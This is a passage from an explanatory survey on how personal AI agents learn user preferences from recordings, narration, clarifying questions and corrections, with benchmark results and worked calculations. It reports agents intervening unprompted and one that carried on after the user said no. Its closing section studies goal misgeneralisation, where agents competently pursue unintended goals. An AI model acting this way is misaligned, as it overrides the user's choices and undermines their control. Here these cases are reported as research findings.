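
- In 11 tasks, the request contradicts the habit. For example, a user who normally takes the cheapest ride asks for a premium one for a special trip.
- In ten, the preference has changed. Most of the user's past flights were in window seats, but the recent ones were all in aisle seats.
- In 13, the usual option is unavailable.

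In the first two groups, agents got fewer of the user's choices right than in the benchmark as a whole, although they operated the apps about as well as usual. In the third group, they asked the user 2.3 times as many questions. An agent can see on the screen that a restaurant is closed, but not that the user has changed their mind.

Neither IFRAgent nor HIM-Agent seems to handle changes in preference well. If a user switched from window seats to aisle seats, IFRAgent's file would still contain "prefers window seats". HIM-Agent picks the record closest to all the others in its group, so the user would have to book many aisle seats to outweigh a long history of window seats. Giving recent records more weight would help, but a few unusual days could then displace a real habit.

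### Acting without a request

When the user says "order lunch", the agent at least knows that they want lunch now. If it acts without being asked, it also has to infer whether the user wants anything, and what. The agent can spoil a requested lunch by choosing the wrong restaurant, but if it misjudges when to act, it interrupts the user or buys food they don't want.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with the 215 routines and with 100 situations in which the user needed no help. The agent received the time, the situation and the user's history, and either suggested something or made no suggestion.

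| Agent | Made a suggestion when a routine applied | Made a suggestion when no help was needed | Suggestion matched the user's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.2% | 94.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 62.0% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with HIM-Agent | 81.4% | 49.0% | 36.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B almost always made a suggestion. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of suggestions that came at the right time) with recall (the share of routines that prompted one), doesn't penalise this enough. Routines make up two thirds of the test, so an agent that always makes a suggestion gets an F1 score of about 81%, higher than the 79.7% of GPT-5.1 with HIM-Agent.

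Moments that call for a suggestion are much rarer in everyday life than in the test. With HIM-Agent, 78% of GPT-5.1's test suggestions came when a routine applied. If only one moment in ten called for a suggestion, that share would fall to about 16% at the same error rates, and many of those suggestions would still be for the wrong thing.

Chen and colleagues tested agents that could also act immediately. In their 64 tasks without a request, the agent could act, propose something or stay silent. They tested each situation with four users, since an agent might order coffee for one person arriving at the office but should leave another alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 84.4% of the easy tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones correctly. It failed 20 tasks. In 12 it intervened when it shouldn't have, and in four it failed to act. In one, it carried on after the user had said no.

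More reasoning can make agents offer help when it isn't needed. In an example from *ProAgentBench* (2026), a user has several browser tabs open. When a model answered directly, it correctly judged that the user needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it concluded that so many tabs might cause information overload and the user might need help. In *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026), a small model first decides whether to intervene, and only then a larger one works out what to suggest. Separating these decisions substantially reduced false alarms.

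### Predicting what the user will do next

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts from a continuous stream of taps and swipes, without any requests. Its agent infers what the user has been doing, predicts what they will want next, and carries it out if they agree. The data include two months of phone use by 90 people. Whenever participants switched apps, the recorder prompted them to briefly describe what they wanted to do. Language models generated most of the 72,511 intentions in the dataset, but all the test data came from real users.

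To infer past intentions, one model describes each action in words, and another divides the descriptions into groups and names the intention behind each group. After training, Qwen-2.5-7B found every boundary between intentions when given reference descriptions, and 92.9% of the boundaries when given model-generated ones.

The boundaries between intentions are easier to find than this suggests, because the recorder started a new intention whenever the user switched apps. If the user leaves the delivery app to answer a message and then comes back, the recorder would count three intentions, although two belong to the same lunch order.

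Naming the intentions was harder. The names had an average similarity of 0.49 to the users' own descriptions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In a sample with correct boundaries, the worst names were mostly too general or left out details. "Order a no-ice Starbucks latte via Meituan", one of Yan and colleagues' examples of an intention, might become "order coffee". That may be enough to predict when the user will want coffee again, but it omits the preferences an agent would need to order the right drink.

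The best model predicted the correct category for a user's next intention, out of about 120, in 54.2% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 43.6% on ten users who were not in its training data. Even a correct category, such as "order food", leaves many details unspecified, including the restaurant.

When the agent inferred, predicted and executed in sequence, it completed the user's actual next task in at most 22.7% of cases. It completed 47.6% when the researchers gave it the true intention instead of its own prediction, so wrong predictions made it fail about half of the tasks it could otherwise have completed. Even with the true intention, it failed more than half of all tasks because of the phone agent's weaknesses.

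Yan and colleagues also tried holding back doubtful suggestions. Another model rated how reliable each suggestion was, and the agent kept only those rated at least 0.6. This removed 60% of the suggestions and raised the success rate among the rest to 29.4%. With a threshold of 0.8, only 14% of the suggestions remained, and 34.6% of those succeeded.

The agent shows its suggestion when the phone wakes up and waits for the user to confirm it. Yan and colleagues have not yet tested whether this is a good moment, or whether people would find the suggestions useful.

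## Narration, questions and corrections from the user

An agent that works only from recordings and logs has to guess what they don't make clear, although the user often knows the answer. The user can provide it by recording a more informative example, explaining a choice aloud, answering a question or correcting a mistake.

### Teaching and doing

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, but people may act differently when they know that someone will learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat, to signal that raw meat mustn't touch other food.

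In their model, a teacher prefers demonstrations that would lead an observer to the right reward function:

P(demonstration | reward, teaching) ∝ P(reward | demonstration)^α

The observer calculates the right-hand probability by Bayes' rule, assuming that the demonstrator is just doing the task. The number α measures how carefully the teacher chooses demonstrations. Suppose a user wants the nearest restaurant and can record an order on one of two days. On the first day, the nearest restaurant is also the cheapest, so the observer gives the user's true intention a probability of 50%. On the second day, the nearest restaurant isn't the cheapest, and the probability is 90%. The user records the second day's order 64% of the time if α = 1 and 91% of the time if α = 4.

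Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. In one experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned it if a partner did well after seeing their routes without knowing the goal. For two of the goals, one way of approaching made the destination clearer. The teaching group used it in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

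In another experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted points. Participants who were teaching made detours over several safe colours and walked back and forth on them. On average, they returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those who were not teaching. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not model teaching, learned the tile values better from the teachers' paths than from the other participants' paths.

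If the researchers had not ruled out positive values for the coloured tiles, the algorithm might have concluded that people walked in circles because they enjoyed it. A lunch agent could make a similar mistake. If a user opens the cheapest restaurant, then goes back and picks the nearest to show which they prefer, the recording looks the same as if they had opened the first one by accident. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues explain that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can show which actions are essential, but only if the observer understands that the demonstrator is trying to communicate.

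### Assuming that the user is teaching

An agent could therefore interpret every recording as a lesson. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, explain why this is risky. Suppose a robot has to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. A person who is just going somewhere takes the pavement half the time if the grass is allowed, and always if it isn't. Starting from even odds, a robot that interprets the person literally becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. A teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that it is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person wasn't teaching.

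Milli and Dragan proved that the possible pairings always rank as follows, from best to worst, though neighbouring pairings can tie:

1. The person teaches, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot interprets them literally.
3. The person just does the task, and the robot interprets them literally.
4. The person just does the task, and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof takes three steps. A teacher does at least as well with a robot that assumes teaching as with a literal robot, because the robot that assumes teaching responds in the best possible way to a teacher. A teacher also does at least as well with a literal robot as someone who is just doing the task, by the definition of a teacher. Someone who is just doing the task does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that assumes teaching, because the literal robot responds in the best possible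 way to that person. So if a robot doesn't know which kind of person it is watching, its worst case is at least as good when it interprets them literally.

On the paths from the coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that about 30% of the teaching group behaved more like the model of just doing the task. This explains only part of the result, so real teachers must also differ from the model of teaching in other ways.

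The same mistake is possible with the company card. An agent that assumes the user is teaching might reason that the user would have paused on the card if it mattered, and conclude that any card will do. An agent that interprets the demonstration literally would leave the question open. A user who presses "record" to create a skill probably intends to teach to some extent, but a user whose phone logs every order doesn't. Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach better instead of building agents that depend on subtle assumptions about how people teach.

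### What models miss without narration

Users can also say what they are doing and why. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 demonstrations totaling 67.5 hours from 54 novices who thought aloud while working in ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The 40 assignments were open-ended, so the recordings contain plenty of hesitation and trial and error.

The researchers used the narration to label short segments of video, then tested models on the video without sound. The models had to identify which of nine states the user was in (such as frustration or exploring options), what the user was trying to do at that moment, whether they needed help, and what kind. For the user's aim and the kind of help, the models chose from four answers.

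| Model | Aim, video only | Aim, with state | Help, video only | Help, with state | Help, with state and aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 72.6% | 55.0% | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 62.6% | 46.0% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 43.8% | 45.1% | 23.7% | 29.2% | 73.9% |

These models are no longer current, but their mistakes still matter for anyone who learns from silent recordings. The best model identified the user's state correctly only 44.6% of the time. The most common mistake was to label users as working purposefully or exploring options when they were frustrated or looking for the cause of a problem. A model that makes this mistake while writing a skill could record a user's struggle with a menu as a required step.

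Knowing the user's aim made it much easier to choose the right kind of help. But InternVideo2.5-8B, which did no better than chance when given only video, got 73.9% once it was told the state and the aim, so the description of the aim must often have revealed the answer. The descriptions were also reviewed labels, which are clearer than what people mutter while they work. GUIDE therefore shows how useful it is to know the user's aim, but not how much of that aim a model could learn from raw narration. The aims are also immediate ones, such as creating a progress bar, and don't include the user's reasons for preferring one result to another.

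### What users should say

Companies that offer recording tools advise users to supply some of the missing information themselves. The advice in the table comes from OpenAI's *Record & Replay* and Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*.

| Advice | Company | What a lunch user might say |
|---|---|---|
| State the goal before recording. | OpenAI | "I want lunch at the office, and my employer pays." |
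| Say which inputs will vary. | OpenAI | "The dishes change, but the address doesn't." |
| Explain why you skip a step. | Anthropic | "I only read the allergy notice when I order for Carla." |
| Explain how you choose between two options. | Anthropic | "I take the nearest place because my break is short." |
| Add hidden preferences and decision points to the finished skill. | OpenAI | "If the company card fails, ask me." |

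This advice to customers is not experimental evidence, but it indicates what the companies expect recordings to omit. The list closely matches the gaps described in earlier sections. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on older office software, similarly supplements its recordings. A model reconstructs the steps from a video and also gets a separate specification of the task, because the video shows how someone attempted the task but not which final state is correct.

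Verbal explanations have weaknesses too. *Show or Tell?* describes a teaching game in which demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances, but explanations lost more of their effectiveness when the teacher and the learner perceived different things. If a user says "I always take the second one" and the agent's screenshot shows the list before it was sorted, the words point to the wrong restaurant. With a narrated recording, the agent can check the narration against the recorded actions.

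Anthropic's tool keeps screenshots from a recording but not the video or audio. If the proposed skill leaves out a reason the user gave aloud, the user should add it before saving, because the agent can't replay the audio.

### The value of a question

After the recording, the agent can ask about whatever is still unclear. One way to measure how much a question would tell it is the *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer reduces the agent's uncertainty:

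expected information gain = H(now) − average H(after the answer), where H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

H is the *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the possible intents. If "nearest" and "cheapest" are equally probable, H is 1 bit. A reliable answer to "nearest or cheapest?" reduces it to zero, a gain of 1 bit. If the agent is already 90% sure of "nearest", the gain is only about 0.47 bits. If the two intents are equally probable but the answer is wrong one time in ten, the gain is about 0.53 bits.

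Information gain doesn't account for the cost of a mistake or an interruption. Suppose an order from the wrong restaurant costs the user the equivalent of €4, and an interruption costs €0.50. If the agent is 50% sure of the restaurant, ordering without asking costs €2 on average, so it should ask. If it is 90% sure, ordering without asking costs €0.40 on average, so it should order. If a mistake cost €100, asking would be worthwhile even when the agent was 99% sure.

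On a day when the nearest restaurant is also the cheapest, asking still gains up to 1 bit of information, which can't change that day's order but could improve later ones. If the nearest and cheapest restaurants differ on 100 days a year, an agent that stays at 90/10 can expect to lose €40 a year by never asking. Asking such questions when saving the skill therefore makes sense, even if no single order would justify the interruption.

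*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation in a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several possible intents and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates how the user would answer various questions and estimates how good the agent's best action would be after each answer. The agent asks a question only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now.

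The researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which each user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples from other users, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, about 13 percentage points more than a model trained to ask questions, and it asked a fifth as many. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information gain gave about equally good answers but asked more questions.

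Letting the user correct a mistake sometimes takes less effort than asking in advance. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas it rose with every other method. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it wouldn't count an answer's value for next month's lunches. The researchers haven't yet tested it with real users.

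### Whether agents ask the right questions

Without such a method, agents ask too few questions. In iPrefBench, the phone benchmark by Ning and colleagues, the best agent asked for only 44% of the details that only the user could supply. Sometimes agents recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking but decided against it. Other times, agents missed that there was a choice to make, and booked a trip on whatever dates the app had filled in.

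Qwen3.8-27B asked for 33.6% of the necessary details when it had no history, but only 21.2% when it had the full history. Past orders can make an agent more confident about details those orders don't reveal, such as how many people are coming to lunch today.

Ning and colleagues then told agents to look for ambiguities and resolve them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85.0% of the necessary details, up from 25.7%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. But it made about one unnecessary request per task, compared with one in every seven tasks before.

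A similar intervention failed in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which had nine models carry out 74 web tasks for simulated users who phrased the same requests in their own ways. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average score on these requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

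The two studies probably got different results because their agents failed for different reasons. Ning and colleagues deliberately left out details that only the user knew. In the other study, 60% of the cases in which agents lost points involved a requirement that the user had mentioned and the agent had tried but failed to meet, and asking a question doesn't help with that. The instructions may also matter, since telling an agent to look for ambiguities is more specific than telling it to ask something.

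Success doesn't prove that the agent understood the request either. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes ambiguous requests for an item on a website, which agents receive along with images from the user's point of view. Three models got the right item in 64 of 84 runs. In 55 of those 64 runs, at least two interpretations were still possible when the agent chose. The agents guessed better than chance, so they probably had some basis for their choices, but a test that checks only the final item can't distinguish a good guess from knowledge.

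Researchers are training models to ask better questions. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless something in their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked too vaguely. They reward a question by how much the user's reply increases the probability of the correct answer:

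reward = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

A reply that raises the probability from 50% to 100% provides 1 bit of information, as in the lunch example. A separate reward teaches the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. This works because the training data include the correct answer and a label for whether the request is ambiguous, but neither exists for a user's private reasons.

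*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents notice obstacles that appear only once they have started working. Its score penalises both missed and unnecessary questions, and training on that score improved a 32-billion-parameter model's judgement. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, performance often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions, while the burden on users increased.

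### When to ask

An agent can ask a useful question too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from instructions and gave it to the agent at set points during the task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tasks. A missing goal means it was unclear what the agent should produce, and a missing input means it was unclear which data to use.

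| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal quickly loses its value, while information about inputs remains useful until about halfway. At the beginning, information about the goal helps much more than information about inputs, but it is less clear that its value declines faster, because both had lost about three quarters of their 10% benefit by the 30% point and some of the groups were very small. Very late information about inputs seemed to do harm, perhaps because the agent had to rework what it had already done.

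In 300 other sessions, agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A lunch-ordering agent that asked this late might fill the basket before asking which restaurant the user wanted.

The user may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that need answers from the same person. An agent can search for the answer itself, which takes time and may fail, or ask early and continue with other parts of the task while it waits. How disruptive an interruption is therefore depends on what the other agents need as well as on the question.

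### What a correction reveals

A user who corrects the agent is responding to a real result, so they don't have to imagine a situation. But a correction can be as ambiguous as a demonstration. Suppose the agent proposes one restaurant and the user replaces it with another that is nearer, more expensive and vegetarian. The user evidently prefers the second restaurant, but any of the three differences could be the reason.

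Robots have the same problem, because moving a robot's arm changes many things at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's motion fixed and let the user move objects around it. If the user moves only a laptop, the correction must be about the laptop. A lunch agent could similarly keep its proposed order and let the user change one condition, such as raising the delivery fee until they would choose another restaurant. This would also show how large a fee the user would accept, which simply replacing the order doesn't.

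The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the user wants. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that ranks the corrected behaviour above the behaviour it replaced and compares the robot's actions just before the person stepped in. If a user who is watching lets the agent choose a restaurant but stops it when it adds cutlery, the restaurant was probably acceptable.

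Treating silence as approval is risky. A user will leave an order alone if changing it takes more effort than the improvement is worth, and they may not know that anything is wrong. In the persona study by Li and colleagues, simulated users considered 56% of failed action tasks done when the agent reported back, but only 27% after they saw what had changed on the website. To get useful corrections, an agent should therefore show the user the actual basket and not just report that lunch is on its way.

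The agent also has to decide how far a correction applies. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that learns from edits to email drafts only if they concern format or style. It would learn from a change of "Best regards" to "Thanks", but ignore a changed date. This prevents many one-off details from becoming rules, but the system would not learn that a user moves every meeting away from Friday. *Promptile* limits the effect of a rejection to similar situations, so a user who rejects "nearest restaurant" for an anniversary dinner can keep it for lunch.

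A user who edits a saved skill from "choose the nearest restaurant" to "choose the cheapest" states a rule, which is clearer than the single example they would give by replacing the restaurant in one order. But the skill may still contain the step "sort by distance and choose the first", so whoever edits the preference has to change that step too.

A user can also correct a skill by recording the task again. If a new recording overlaps with an existing skill, Anthropic's tool proposes an update, which the user can read and accept or dismiss. If the user chose the cheapest restaurant in the new recording only because the nearest one was closed, accepting the update could make the skill choose the cheapest restaurant every time.

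## What the tests of generalisation show

An agent that has learned to order lunch for one user will eventually face a situation that no recording covers. Researchers have tested agents on several kinds of change, but more often on small changes than large ones. The meaning of the results depends on how each test counts success, how many tasks and people it includes, and whether it could have missed a wrong guess about the user.

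### Five kinds of change

For the lunch agent, the changes could be:

- *New values in the same task.* The user wants lunch on Friday instead of Tuesday, or a different dish.
- *A new setting.* The user moves to another office, with other restaurants nearby.
- *A new application.* The user switches to another delivery app.
- *A new kind of task.* The user asks the agent to book a table for dinner.
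- *A new user.* A colleague with other habits starts using the agent.

New values test whether the agent knows which details of a recording to replace, and a new setting tests whether it knows why the user chose a restaurant. A new app tests whether it can apply what it knows without familiar buttons. A new kind of task tests how far a preference applies, since someone who wants a nearby lunch may happily travel for dinner. A new user tests the agent's learning method and its prior, because what it learned about the old user isn't evidence about the new one.

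The table sorts the main tests by what changed between the agent's evidence and the test. Users count as real if people made their own choices, synthetic if researchers or language models invented the choices, and absent if the correct result doesn't depend on who is asking.

| Study | What changed | Users |
|---|---|---|
| *UI-Mate*, main tests | Nothing | Absent |
| *Work2Skill*, demonstrated tasks | Nothing | One synthetic user, or absent |
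| *Work2Skill*, variants | Mostly new values | One synthetic user |
| *ALLOY* | New values | 12 real |
| SMARTedit | New values (later items in the same edit) | One of the researchers |
| DITTO | New values (another text of the same type) | Real |
| Gröner and Chiou | New values (the next summary) | 30 real, others synthetic |
| *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* | New tasks from the same family | Absent |
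| *TidyBot* | New objects | Synthetic |
| Xu and colleagues | New setting | Synthetic |
| Wu and colleagues | New requests from the same users | 9 real, 31 synthetic |
| *PersonalAlign* | Later requests from the same users | 91 real |
| *iPrefBench* | New requests, some with a changed preference | One synthetic user |
| LongNAP | Later weeks, and new users | 20 real, 5 of them held out in one test |
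| *Act2Intention* | Later actions, and new users | Real, 10 of them held out in one test |
| *FSPO* | New users | Synthetic and real |
| REVOIR | New users | Synthetic |
| Li and colleagues, *PersonaCUABench* | New users, same tasks, no demonstrations | 44 synthetic |

None of these studies appears to report a separate result for agents that learned about a user in one application and then served the same user in another. This is a serious gap because people often replace their apps. The studies also test new kinds of task only when these are mixed in with a user's ordinary requests. The two studies of phone logs together held out only 15 real people for testing.

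### What a score counts

Suppose a user has two delivery apps and opens either one without caring which. Even a perfect model of this user would match only half of their choices. The highest achievable score on a test that requires an exact match is therefore below 100%, and we can't tell how far below without seeing the user face the same choice several times under the same conditions. A score of 50% could mean that the agent predicts poorly or that the user has no preference. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their two scores by accepting any suitable action, but an agent that ignores the user can then score as well as one that doesn't.

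Success rates also don't measure whether the agent did the task the way the user wanted. In the persona study by Li and colleagues, agents met 68.9% of the original requirements when they got a task in its original wording, but only 44.1% when simulated users asked for the same task in their own words. Agents lost some points for doing what the user asked. In one task, hiring someone through a freelancing site, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The automatic check counted this as a failure, but the user rated the result 5 out of 5. Such stops account for 11.2% of the runs that scored below the original request.

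Some runs also met every requirement but got low ratings. Of 646 runs for simulated users that met every requirement, only 62.7% got the top rating, and 25.9% got a rating of 3 or lower. When the agents fully completed a task in its original wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. A language model played the users and rated the results, so we don't know how satisfied real people would have been. Still, the difference is large enough to show that an agent can complete a task without satisfying the person who asked for it.

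A high score also means little without a comparison to an agent that has seen no demonstrations. In Xu and colleagues' household tests, GPT-5.5 could name most placement preferences from common sense and the scene alone. Even if demonstrations raise the score, they may have taught the agent how an app works rather than what the user likes. Giving the agent someone else's recording of the same task could separate the two. Suppose Anne and Ben want different things. If Anne's recording helps the agent serve Ben as much as Ben's own does, the agent has learned how to use the app but has learned nothing about Ben.

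### Six tasks out of 64

In *Work2Skill*, skills raised GPT-5.5's success rate on the 64 variants by 9.4 percentage points, a difference of six tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks the agent completed only with skills and how many it completed only without them, but the two success rates show only the difference between those counts.

An exact paired test takes this into account. It ignores tasks that had the same outcome with and without the skill, because they don't favour either. If the skill made no difference, each remaining task would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

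p = 2 × P(at least *g* heads in *g* + *l* tosses)

Here *g* is the number of tasks gained and *l* the number lost, with *g* greater than *l*. If GPT-5.5 gained six tasks and lost none, p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If it gained nine and lost three, p is about 0.15, and if it gained 20 and lost 14, p is about 0.4. All three splits would give the same 9.4-point gain, but the first would be reasonable evidence that the skills help and the last would be almost no evidence. With twice as many tasks (128) and the same proportions as in the middle case, 18 gained and six lost, p would fall from about 0.15 to about 0.02.

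The evidence for the 25-point gain on the demonstrated tasks is much stronger. The net gain is 16 tasks, and even if GPT-5.5 gained 24 and lost eight, p would be below 0.01.

Claude Opus 4.8 and the larger Qwen model also gained six variants each, and the smaller Qwen model gained four. Four similar gains are more convincing than one, particularly since each model wrote its own skills. But the results aren't four independent experiments, because all four models worked from the same recordings and attempted the same tasks. If six of the recordings happened to be unusually helpful, every model could have gained on those six tasks.

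For claims about new users, the relevant sample size is the number of people. LongNAP was tested on five held-out users. Even if a method helped all five, the same calculation would give p = 0.06, however many thousand actions each had recorded. Similarly, all of MobileIAR's instructions derive from the behaviour of nine people.

Agents can also get different results on the same task, because language models generate text partly at random. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks. The agent scored 90.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs, and got the same score every time on 48 of the 50 tasks. Repeating runs therefore adds little for a strong agent on fairly short tasks, and adding tasks would be better. Weaker agents may be less consistent, as may agents on longer tasks.

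### MyPCBench and its scores

Most tests of computer-use agents start with an almost empty computer, from which the agent can learn nothing about its owner. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a computer filled with the records of one fictional user, Michael Scott, who manages a paper company in the sitcom *The Office*. He has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and 402 food-delivery orders, spread over 17 web apps that imitate services such as Gmail and Uber. The records are consistent across apps. His trip to Philadelphia, for example, appears as a booking, two card charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes and chat messages.

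The 184 tasks are based on requests from users of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In 64 of them, the agent has to take one well-defined action, such as sending a colleague 100 dollars after checking that she is among the user's contacts. In others, it has to combine information from several apps, for instance to find out whether the user can afford two trips that are four weeks apart. In eleven, it has to answer a question about a habit that isn't written down anywhere, such as how much the user usually tips on food delivery. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved nine of these eleven tasks (82%) and GPT-5.5 fully solved five (45%). These tasks come closest to testing whether an agent can infer a preference from behaviour, but the agent knows from the question which habit to look for, whereas an agent ordering lunch has to realise by itself that the user's tipping habits matter.

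Another language model grades each task against an average of 6.5 criteria. The *rubric score* gives partial credit, while the *perfect rate* counts only tasks that meet every criterion.

The table combines the official leaderboard, as reproduced in Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026) in July, with results that Aggarwal and colleagues published in September.

| Agent | Rubric score | Perfect rate | Tasks |
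|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.3–93.6% | – | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.8% | 62.0% | 184 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 55.4% | 184 |
| Qwen-CUA | 84.3% | 58.7% | 184 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 45.1% | 184 |

GPT-6 Astra's score of about 90% includes partial credit, so it can't be compared directly with the 62% of tasks that Claude solves. The rubric scores are roughly comparable, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 38 tasks to preserve the ranking of agents on the full set. The range covers four settings for how much the model reasons. More reasoning didn't consistently raise the score, and one task is worth 2.6 points, so the differences between settings may be chance.

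The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In one group of tasks in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a higher rubric score than Qwen-3.7 (81.8 against 79.2), but its perfect rate was only 25%, compared with 60% for Qwen-3.7. GPT-5.5 must often have missed just one or two criteria. A user might not consider a task nearly successful if everything was right except the delivery address.

Scores for the same model can also differ between publications. Jang and colleagues report a perfect rate of 39.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the leaderboard lists 50.5%. The average number of steps is the same in both, so the difference may come from regrading the same runs. This 11-point difference is larger than the gain from skills on the Work2Skill variants. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the grading stays fixed.

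With only one user, the benchmark can't test whether an agent adapts to different people. That user is Michael Scott, a television character, so a language model may guess some of his tastes from training data about the show instead of his records, though not his average tip. The computer also returns to the same state before every task, so an agent can't learn from one request to the next.

### Success with the wrong goal

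An agent that had inferred the wrong goal could still do well on all of these tests if that goal called for the same actions as the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with video games. In one game, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, because it had learned to move right.

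*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in new circumstances but pursues a different goal from the intended one. It can be harder to notice than incompetence, because nothing seems to go wrong along the way. For example, a lunch agent might handle an unfamiliar app, pay with the right card and have the food delivered to the right desk, but order from the cheapest restaurant when the user wanted the nearest.

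The goal an agent learns can depend on tendencies that nobody chose. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" fitted the training equally well, so the agent's preference for colour over shape must have come from how it learns. In the lunch example, the prior plays this role.

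An agent can also learn to treat a step towards the goal as a goal in itself. One agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed the reward. Similarly, an agent that has watched a user collect discount codes before ordering might keep collecting codes it can't use.

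These agents learned by trial and error from a correct reward, not from demonstrations. So even if a user could state exactly what they want, training an agent to achieve it would not guarantee that the agent had adopted that goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this problem from *goal misspecification*, where the system is given the wrong goal.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner. No fixed number of informative examples is always enough.

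*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few examples that distinguish the right goal from a wrong one may not be enough. Ordinary training maximises the average score. If the nearest restaurant is also the cheapest on 98% of days, an agent that follows the wrong rule is still right on those days, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising the largest *regret*, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible result in a given situation, so that failures on rare days count as much as failures on common ones. In theory this prevents goal misgeneralisation. In experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced it but did not eliminate it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that when several goals fit an agent's training, the agent may learn to pursue the wrong one in other situations.

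An average test score hides the problem for the same reason. An agent with the wrong rule would score 98% on a random sample of lunch orders, and its few failures would look like ordinary slips. Testers therefore need to find the days on which plausible goals would lead to different orders, and report those results separately. The 34 tasks in iPrefBench where the habit is misleading are a test of this kind, as is the preference for putting fruit on the bed in Xu and colleagues' benchmark.

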